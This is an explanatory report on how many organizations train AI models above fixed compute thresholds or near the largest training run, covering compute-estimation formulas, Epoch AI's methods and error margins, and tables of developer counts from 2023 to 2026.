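# How many organizations can train AI models near the frontier, and how many pass fixed compute thresholds

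## Training compute and the two ways of counting

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. The kind of model behind ChatGPT is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into a prediction. Training means running data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can work out the total before training begins. For both reasons, researchers and lawmakers treat training compute as a rough measure of how advanced a model is.

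People who estimate how many organizations can build advanced AI tend to use training compute, measured in FLOP, and they can count in two ways. One is to count every organization that has reached a fixed amount of compute. The other is to count every organization that has come close to the compute of the largest model at the time. The two methods give different answers, mainly because the largest model keeps getting larger.

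GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful reference point. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. It estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, which is a little under two orders of magnitude less. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order is a factor of about 3.2.

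FLOP, a total amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

### How big is a run?

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. The amount of compute attributed to it depends on what is counted. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and ignores differences in numerical precision. It includes pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, and records fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, in a separate column.

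The total excludes experiments, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 when experiments are included. Because a firm's newest model may not have used the most training compute, the "largest run" at a given date means the run with the most known or estimated compute, however old it is.

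There are two standard ways to work out the size. The first starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the factor of six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice that, or four, which brings the total to six. The formula counts only active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into parts, only a few of which process any given token, and the idle parts do no arithmetic.

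Take a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, all of them active, and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text. The European Commission used this case in its guidelines for AI developers, as the news site PPC Land reported. The formula gives

6 × (3.8×10^9) × (3.3×10^12) ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP

which is the Commission's own figure. GPT-4 took about 280 times as much. The shortcut leaves out some operations, chiefly those that relate the tokens of a long text to one another, but it holds up well. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues give 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06×10^25 from a fuller calculation.

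The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Its worked example is an OpenAI image model from 2020, which took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The total would be the same for 25 chips running for 100 days.

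Because chips differ in speed, a mixed fleet is usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts other chips by dividing their rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion.

### Fixed lines and a moving frontier

A fixed threshold is a set amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 FLOP that American rules have used. A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, such as one tenth, so it rises when the largest run grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call the two kinds "absolute" and "frontier-connected". They suggest that a regulator might use the second kind by setting extra reporting requirements, for the next three months, for any new model trained with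 at least a tenth of the compute of today's largest.

Epoch AI's database draws a similar contrast between "large-scale" models, those above 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" models, those in the top ten by compute when they were released. A top ten is useful for tracking growth but not for counting, because the count is always ten. This report therefore sets its frontier-relative thresholds as fractions of the largest run, so the count can rise or fall.

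The fixed count is the number of organizations at or above a fixed threshold, and the near-frontier count is the number at or above a frontier-relative threshold.

The two thresholds separate faster when the compute used in the largest training runs grows faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a compute level that matches the frontier this year is a fifth of the frontier next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. It falls to a tenth of the frontier in about 17 months (20 months at 4x growth, 15 at 6x).

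That figure also helps interpret the follower lag, the time between the leader's first run of a given size and another organization's first run of that size. A follower that trails by more than about 17 months will still reach every fixed threshold eventually, but if the trend holds, it will never reach a tenth of the leader's current training compute.

The fivefold rate fits the first years well. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP to train. The largest known run therefore grew about 22-fold in the just under two years from GPT-4 to Grok-3, or almost exactly 5x a year. The largest publicly known runs have grown more slowly since then. An Epoch AI summary names Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for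 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is only about double the figure for Grok-3, far less than the trend would have implied.

Developers disclose little, and a larger training run may well exist. Epoch AI also fits its growth rate to the five largest models at each date, so the rate responds slowly to a pause at the top. Still, 5x describes the average since 2020 better than it describes the past year and a half. When the largest training run stops growing, a threshold tied to it stops rising too, and other developers get a chance to catch up.

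Even so, the threshold of one tenth of the largest known run has risen a lot. It was about 2×10^24 FLOP when GPT-4 was the largest and is nearly 10^26 now that the largest is nearly 10^27, so GPT-4 would now fall short by a factor of almost five. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) projected that at 4x growth the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024, and that by 2026 they would be more than a thousand times larger than models at 10^24. Models first passed 10^26 a couple of months later than projected, and the second projection is about right, judging by the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

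### Models, organizations that have trained one, and organizations that could

People discussing "how many" often confuse three counts: models released above some level, organizations that have trained at least one such model, and organizations that could train one with the chips they have. OpenAI is an example of how much these counts can differ.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Eight were OpenAI's: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, the reasoning models o1 and o3, and the video generator Sora. OpenAI therefore adds eight to a count of models but only one to a count of organizations that have trained such a model. The count of models also depends more on the counting rule. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned variants separately, but it includes o1 and o3, which it thinks OpenAI probably built on top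 of an existing frontier model. A stricter definition of a new training run would exclude those two and leave six, but OpenAI would still count as one organization.

Whether OpenAI belongs among the organizations that *could* train such a model depends on whether we count the chips a firm owns or the chips it uses. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI uses, and it rents mainly from Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI therefore scores close to zero if only owned chips count, but it could train models of this size many times over with the chips it uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's work took up 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

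Microsoft is the opposite case. None of the 33 models is Microsoft's, but Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If a list of organizations able to train includes both the owner of a data center and the company renting it, it may count the same chips twice.

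"Could train" also needs a time limit, because by the hardware formula even a modest cluster will reach 10^25 FLOP if it runs long enough. In practice, better chips and methods arrive during a long run, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. An organization also needs skilled staff, data and a reason to spend the money. A count based on hardware therefore gives something like an upper bound on the organizations ready to start now, while a count based on released models gives a lower bound. Rahman and colleagues point out that a lab may train a large model and never announce it, so the second count can miss some organizations. They called it useful to determine which organizations are capable of training such models, but left that outside the scope of their work.

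### Why people count

Which count to use depends on the purpose. A regulator that has to examine every model above a threshold needs to know how many models there will be, because each assessment takes expert staff. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number may build too little capacity to enforce their own rules. The number of organizations near the frontier is more useful for judging competition. Kumar and Manning look at the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. At most two developers can work at that scale if the share is 50%, and in principle twenty can if it is 5%. An international agreement to limit AI development would have to cover the organizations that could train a dangerous model, including those that have never tried,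 and the states that host them.

For that last purpose, distance from the largest run may be the wrong measure. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training phases. The strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure says only "most". But if 10^26 FLOP is enough for leading abilities, the level that matters for an agreement is fixed, well below the largest runs, and within reach of many more parties. At the rate Lee calculated for Fairwater Atlanta, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a week, and a data center a fifteenth the size would need about three months.

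## How a run's compute is estimated and how errors change the count

Counting the organizations above 10^25 FLOP requires finding the models and estimating each one's training compute. The fullest public attempt is the mid-2025 list of 33 models, and Epoch AI has described in some detail how it compiled it.

### Finding the models

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases by leading labs, models at the top of benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. It went through all the recent releases of seven companies it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly.

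For lesser-known developers, Epoch AI worked backwards from performance. It looked for any model that scored at least as high as the weakest of three models it placed above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection AI's Inflection-2). The scores came from language benchmarks, such as MMLU's exam questions and GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and from the leaderboards Chatbot Arena and HELM. For Chinese models, Epoch AI used two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, and a lower cutoff. It looked at every model that ranked above models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Meta's Llama-3 70B.

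A search for models by performance could miss a developer that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. Newcomers are probably the most likely to be missed this way.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the leading ones with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better with users, and both developers had ample chips, so Epoch AI listed both models, along with Veo 3. It listed no image models, some of the best of which came from developers too small to afford a run of this size. It also searched audio, biology and game-playing and found no runs this large.

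### Three ways to estimate compute

If a developer publishes enough information, analysts can estimate a run's compute either from parameters and data or from hardware and time. Epoch AI prefers the first formula because the second usually requires a guess at utilization, which its database gives for only 63 of 3,731 models. The guess has a limited effect, since assuming 50% instead of 30% raises the estimate by a factor of 1.7. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta documented unusually well, Epoch AI used both formulas. About 1.7 million chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilization gave 7.7×10^23 FLOP, while 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gave 8.4×10^23, or 9% more.

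Some estimates rely mainly on the cost of training. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud company's rental price for chips to get chip-hours, then converted those to FLOP. Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" led to an estimate of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

When a developer gives no usable details, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. The curve is S-shaped because scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale. Epoch AI then reads off the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question. The estimate is the median of these values across all available benchmarks.

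The method's weak point is that developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It gave no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch had estimated this way.

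To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the missing models' compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst estimate, for DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high. For counting, the size of an error matters less than whether it moves a model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5×10^25. When Epoch AI removed the whole Llama-3 family at once, the 70B model was estimated at 2.0×10^25, though Meta had used only 6.3×10^24. These were the only two models in the test just under the threshold, and the one model above it was correctly placed above it. Seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, but improving efficiency would produce an upward one.

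Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do a lot of extra computation while answering a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. A curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI put o1 and o3 on the list without a compute figure.

Even among ordinary models, larger ones don't always score higher on benchmarks. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, comes from benchmark scores, so it is too low if the model scored poorly for its size.

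### How sure are the estimates?

Epoch AI's database has three confidence grades for compute estimates, each meant as a 90% interval: within a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely", and about 31 for "Speculative". Guessing the utilization still leaves an estimate Confident, but not knowing the numerical precision of the arithmetic can lower it to Likely. For the whole interval to lie above 10^25, a Confident estimate must be at least about 3×10^25 and a Likely one at least 10^26.

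Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate because the figure depends on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the grade means the true figure could be anywhere from about 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The extremes are hard to believe, but other estimates depend on this one. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4×10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0×10^25, assuming that the model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed.

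The mid-2025 list labels 9 of the 33 models as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative models have no compute figure.

### What happens near the line

Twelve developers have at least one model on the list. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have a model estimated at 5×10^25 or more. The other seven are closer to the line:

| Developer | Largest listed model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
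|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0×10^25 | Company's own figure |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1×10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1×10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | Cluster details and benchmark scores |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5×10^25 | Parameters and data |
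| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6×10^25 | Benchmark scores |

Inflection AI, Aramco (the Saudi oil company) and Huawei qualify only through models estimated at 1.0 to 1.1×10^25, so an overestimate of 10 or 15% would be enough to remove any of them. Raising the threshold to 2×10^25 would also remove Nvidia and reduce the count from twelve to eight. The count would also be eight at the original threshold if every estimate were twice too high. Of the remaining eight, Mistral exceeds the higher threshold by just 5%, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, exceeds it only through GLM-4-Plus, whose compute was estimated from benchmark results. If that estimate is too high by the average error, a factor of 2.2, the model's true compute is 1.6×10^25.

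Errors could also raise the count. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. Some of them would add a model but not a developer. For example, the video generator Seedance is made by ByteDance, which is already on the list. Kling, another video generator, would add Kuaishou as a thirteenth developer.

The near-frontier count has an extra source of error because its threshold, a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, is itself an estimate. When Grok-3 was the largest known run, the threshold was 4.6×10^25 FLOP. On the list's figures, Google passed it with Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0×10^25, Meta with the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2×10^25, and OpenAI with GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25. If Grok-3 had actually used 50% more compute, the threshold would have been 6.9×10^25 and all three models would have fallen below it, although Google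 and OpenAI had newer models with no figure that may well have been larger. A modest error in the estimate for the largest run can therefore remove several organizations from this count, whereas at a fixed threshold an error in one model's estimate can change only whether that model's developer is counted.

### Rules about who and what to count

Two people who agree on every estimate can still get different counts if they define "model" or "organization" differently.

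Counting fine-tuned versions separately mostly affects the number of models, but it can also change the number of organizations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The compute figure in Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer started from, so a company that lightly adapted Llama 3.1 405B would appear with at least 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Meta. Epoch AI keeps such variants off its 10^25 list partly because it expected EU law to leave most of them out. Anyone who filters the database by compute alone has to remove them by hand.

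A model can enter the database as soon as its developer announces it, so Behemoth was listed while Meta was still training it. But labs have ample compute for runs they never announce. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only around 10% of this went to the final training runs of its released models. A secret run by OpenAI would not change a count of organizations above 10^25, because OpenAI is already included. The count would miss an organization, such as a government program, that trained a large model and never announced one. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become public.

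Dropping the video models would cut the list from 33 models to 30 but remove none of the twelve developers, since OpenAI and Google have other models on it.

Recent counts also tend to be too low. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months, according to *Inclusion*, its guide to which models the database covers. Epoch also keeps adding older models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field that draws on the database, notes that its yearly totals may not match those in the previous edition for that reason. A trend is more reliable if all its points come from one version of the data.

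The count also depends on whether it includes developers that have stopped training large models. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024, and the startup turned to selling AI services to businesses. Inflection still belongs in a count of every developer that has ever passed 10^25, which can never fall. Leaving it out means counting only active developers, which requires a cutoff, such as a large run in the past two years. Microsoft doesn't qualify by hiring Inflection's staff, only by training its own models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) describes as developed from scratch.

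The count also depends on whether labs are grouped under their parent company. Epoch AI's database lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organizations, while Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work under Google. The parent company is usually the better unit for regulation or competition, since it controls the chips and the budget, but the lab may be better for counting how many teams know how to run such a training job.

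As of September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defined the frontier as the top ten models, but it later narrowed the definition to the top five.

### Estimating closed models in late 2026

Developers now disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, which added 55 new indicators, made several others stricter and assessed some companies for the first time, but disclosure is still low. Training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about how they built their models. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published a training compute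 figure of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025. Nvidia, which declined to take part, and Zhipu AI, which did not reply, are both among the developers near the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration, the inputs to both formulas, for several of their most resource-intensive models. The practice continued in 2026. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists GPT-5.6's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

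The benchmark method cannot easily fill the gap, because most leading models now reason before they answer and differences in efficiency have become very large. *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the startup Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's compute and roughly half of GPT-3's. Inferring the size of Magic's run from DeepSeek's results would give about 7.5×10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold.

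The remaining evidence is mostly about hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. OpenAI gave the figure as electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, that many chips could do about 5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A training run on a tenth of them over the same period would use about 5×10^26 FLOP. The actual size of a run depends on how the lab divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers, which outsiders rarely know.

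Estimates for the newest closed models are correspondingly imprecise. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that the first models to grow notably larger than GPT-4 while using all the other current techniques were probably Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and puts the increase at 10 to 25 times. With Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that means roughly 2 to 5×10^26 FLOP. Both models would easily pass a 10^25 threshold anywhere in that range. But the lower figure is only about twice a threshold of 10^26, or twice a tenth of the largest run if that run used nearly 10^27, and the benchmark method's average error is larger than a factor of two.

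## The two counts in the record

At the end of 2023, three developers had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI, Google and Inflection AI. They were also the only three within a factor of ten of the largest run. The number that close to the largest run rose to as many as 15 at the end of 2024, then fell to 5 by September 2025. By then, 13 developers had passed 10^25 FLOP.

| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | Developers at 10^25 or more | Developers at 10^26 or more | Within one order of magnitude of the largest | Within half an order |
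|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Mid-2025 | Grok-3, 3.5×10^26 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4, 5.0×10^26 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 | 13 or more | about 4 | about 4 | 2 to 4 |

The first four rows come from a list that Epoch AI published with its analysis of long-run compute trends. It gives each model's developer, publication date and estimated compute, so anyone can recalculate both counts for any date up to September 2025. The list omits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the 2025 rows add it using the estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models. The last row is much less reliable because it uses scattered outside estimates. In every row, a developer's position depends on the largest model it had announced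 by that date, even if its newest model was smaller.

Eight developers passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu AI. Huawei and Alibaba followed in 2025. The near-frontier count grew even faster in 2024 because no model in the data exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute for more than 14 months. A tenth of that compute was 5×10^24 FLOP, half the fixed threshold. Alibaba, Amazon, China Telecom and the startup Reka AI therefore counted as near the frontier that year, although none had yet reached 10^25 FLOP.

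Models multiplied faster than developers did. Kumar and Manning give 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and, citing Epoch AI's data, 24 at the end of 2024. With 33 on the mid-2025 list, half a year had added nine models but only one new developer, Huawei. (The dated list would give just 16 models for the end of 2024, since it leaves out those without a compute figure.)

Some of the counts in the table are close calls. Amazon's Titan, at 4.8×10^24 FLOP, fell 4% short of the near-frontier threshold at the end of 2023. Google's largest model with a compute figure is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, which is exactly at the September 2025 threshold of 5.0×10^25 FLOP. Google has released several stronger models since then, but Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google almost certainly belongs in the near-frontier group for September 2025,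 and it may have belonged in the 10^26 column too.

### GPT-4.5 and the mid-2025 list

On its own, the mid-2025 list has two developers above 10^26 FLOP, xAI (Grok-3, 4.6×10^26) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26). The Anthropic figure is close to a guess. Epoch AI reasoned that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4×10^25 FLOP, and that Opus 4 was larger and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. From this it estimated a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so Opus 4 could easily be below 10^26.

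OpenAI is missing from that pair only because the list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. In the dated list, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1×10^26 FLOP, more than three times as much. The dated list also has a lower figure for Grok-3, 3.5×10^26 FLOP. With that figure, the largest known training run grew about 17-fold between GPT-4 and Grok-3, or 4.3x a year, rather than about 22-fold.

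The hardware evidence supports the higher figure for GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It drew on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, among other things. An H100 can do about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With 40% utilization, the smallest cluster and the shortest run give

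40,000 × (9.9×10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2×10^26 FLOP

and the largest cluster and longest run give about 5.6×10^26. To get down to 6.4×10^25, OpenAI would have had to run the smallest cluster for the shortest time at about 21% utilization, well below what is normal for a large run. So OpenAI very probably passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025.

The revision hardly changes how many developers were near the frontier in mid-2025, but it does change which ones:

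| Figures used | Within one order of magnitude | Within half an order |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 list | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | xAI, Anthropic |
| Dated list alone | xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu AI | xAI, OpenAI |
| Dated list plus Claude Opus 4 | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Zhipu AI | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic |

The first two rows have the same totals, five and two, but different members. In the second row, Zhipu AI replaces Anthropic in the wider group, and OpenAI replaces Anthropic in the narrower one. Anthropic drops out because its largest model in that row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 3.3×10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold of 3.5×10^25. Zhipu AI qualifies with 3.6×10^25, a figure derived from benchmark scores. xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta are in the wider group in every version.

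Two smaller revisions affect the number of models but not the number of developers. Epoch AI's dated list puts Inflection-2.5 at 8.0×10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, though Inflection AI still qualifies through Inflection-2. The same list puts Meta's video generator Movie Gen at 1.6×10^24 FLOP, whereas the mid-2025 list described it as slightly under 10^25. The lower figure weakens the case for listing OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, which rested partly on their being better than Movie Gen. Epoch AI's spending analysis used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released to the public, so that model could be on either side of the threshold.

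### How close counts as near?

There are two common ways to define the frontier. One takes a fixed number of the models with the most compute, such as the top ten (Epoch AI's earlier choice) or the top five (its later one), regardless of the gaps between them. The other takes every model whose compute is within a set range of the largest model's, usually 0.5, 1, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The share of the leader's compute needed to rank in the top ten varies widely. In Epoch AI's dated list, the tenth-largest model had about 5% of the leader's compute at the end of 2023, 42% at the end of 2024 and 6% in September 2025.

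The number of models that *enter* the top ten does carry some information. Fifteen models released in 2024 were in the top ten on the day they came out, compared with only five in the first nine months of 2025. As with the near-frontier count, this is because more new models can get onto the list when the top of it stands still than after it jumps.

The number of developers counted as near the frontier depends heavily on the distance allowed. In September 2025, 2 developers were within half an order of magnitude of Grok 4, 5 were within one order and 9 were within one and a half. The counts below use one order of magnitude unless another distance is given, because estimation errors affect it less than half an order. Half an order picks out developers competing at the same scale, but it is only a factor of 3.2, and estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so that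 count changes with almost every revision.

Kumar and Manning counted models, not developers, at all three distances. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best of their time. These are the numbers they observed for models released in each year:

| Distance from the largest model | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
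|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within half an order of magnitude | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Within one order | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Within one and a half orders | 11 | 27 | 22 | 17 |

The narrowest count barely moves, while the count within one order of magnitude nearly triples in a year and then shrinks, partly because the largest run stood out more in some years than in others. According to Kumar and Manning, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute used to train all the notable models of 2020, the year with the lowest count. In 2022 the largest model, Google's Minerva, accounted for only 15%, and 16 models were within one order of magnitude of it. In 2023 Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for 37%, and the count was 11. These are only three years, but one would expect this pattern, since a run that uses much of a year's compute leaves less for other runs of similar size.

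The figure of 11 for 2023 is higher than the three developers in the first row of the opening table partly because it counts models, and Google and OpenAI each had two that qualified. Most of the difference comes from timing. Kumar and Manning define nearness relative to the largest model trained to date, so they compare a model released in January with the largest model at that time. The table compares every model with the largest at the end of the year. In early 2023 the largest model was Minerva, at 2.7×10^24 FLOP, and Meta's LLaMA-65B counted as near the frontier with 5.5×10^23. By December that was about 1% of the compute used to train the largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

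Both rules can be applied to the models in Epoch AI's dated list. Ten 2023 models were within one order of magnitude of the leader on their release date, close to Kumar and Manning's count of eleven. Five were within one order of magnitude of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Anthropic's Claude 2, xAI's Grok-1, Amazon's Titan, and Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were near the frontier when they came out but not by the end of the year.

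Each rule suits a different purpose. A regulator deciding whether a new model needs extra scrutiny has to judge it on the day of its release, as Kumar and Manning do. Someone counting how many developers are competitive now needs the leader's current size.

### Why Epoch AI's median is only three

Epoch AI also has a series of near-frontier models, with a historical median of just 3. It counts notable models with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far, a definition that sounds almost the same as Kumar and Manning's. Both studies leave out models with no compute estimate, so missing estimates can't account for the gap between their counts.

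The two counts differ mainly in the period they cover. Epoch AI's series starts in 2010, when very few researchers trained large neural networks, and its median gives those early years as much weight as recent ones. Epoch AI fits a trend to the series that grows 11% a year and reaches 11 models in 2030. Extending the trend backwards gives about six models in 2024 and between one and two in 2010. Epoch AI also mentions a rapid increase in the count between 2019 and 2024, so a median of 3 was already a poor description of the years Kumar and Manning looked at.

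Some of the rest comes from how variants are counted. Epoch AI merges the variants of a base model, while Kumar and Manning do not describe doing so. This matters a good deal for 2022, when Google released Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, all further-trained versions of PaLM at 2.5 to 2.7×10^24 FLOP. Merging them with PaLM would turn four near-frontier models into one.

"About three models near the frontier" and "between 7 and 19" are both fair readings of the same database. Neither is a count of developers, and the larger range is more relevant for the past few years.

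### What one large run does to the count

On February 16, 2025, there were 15 developers within a factor of ten of the largest run in Epoch AI's dated list. xAI released Grok-3 the next day and the number fell to 5, because the cutoff, a tenth of the largest run, rose from 5×10^24 to 3.5×10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Amazon and five others dropped out of the count, though they had lost no chips. The number of developers past the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP did not change, because xAI had already passed it with Grok-2.

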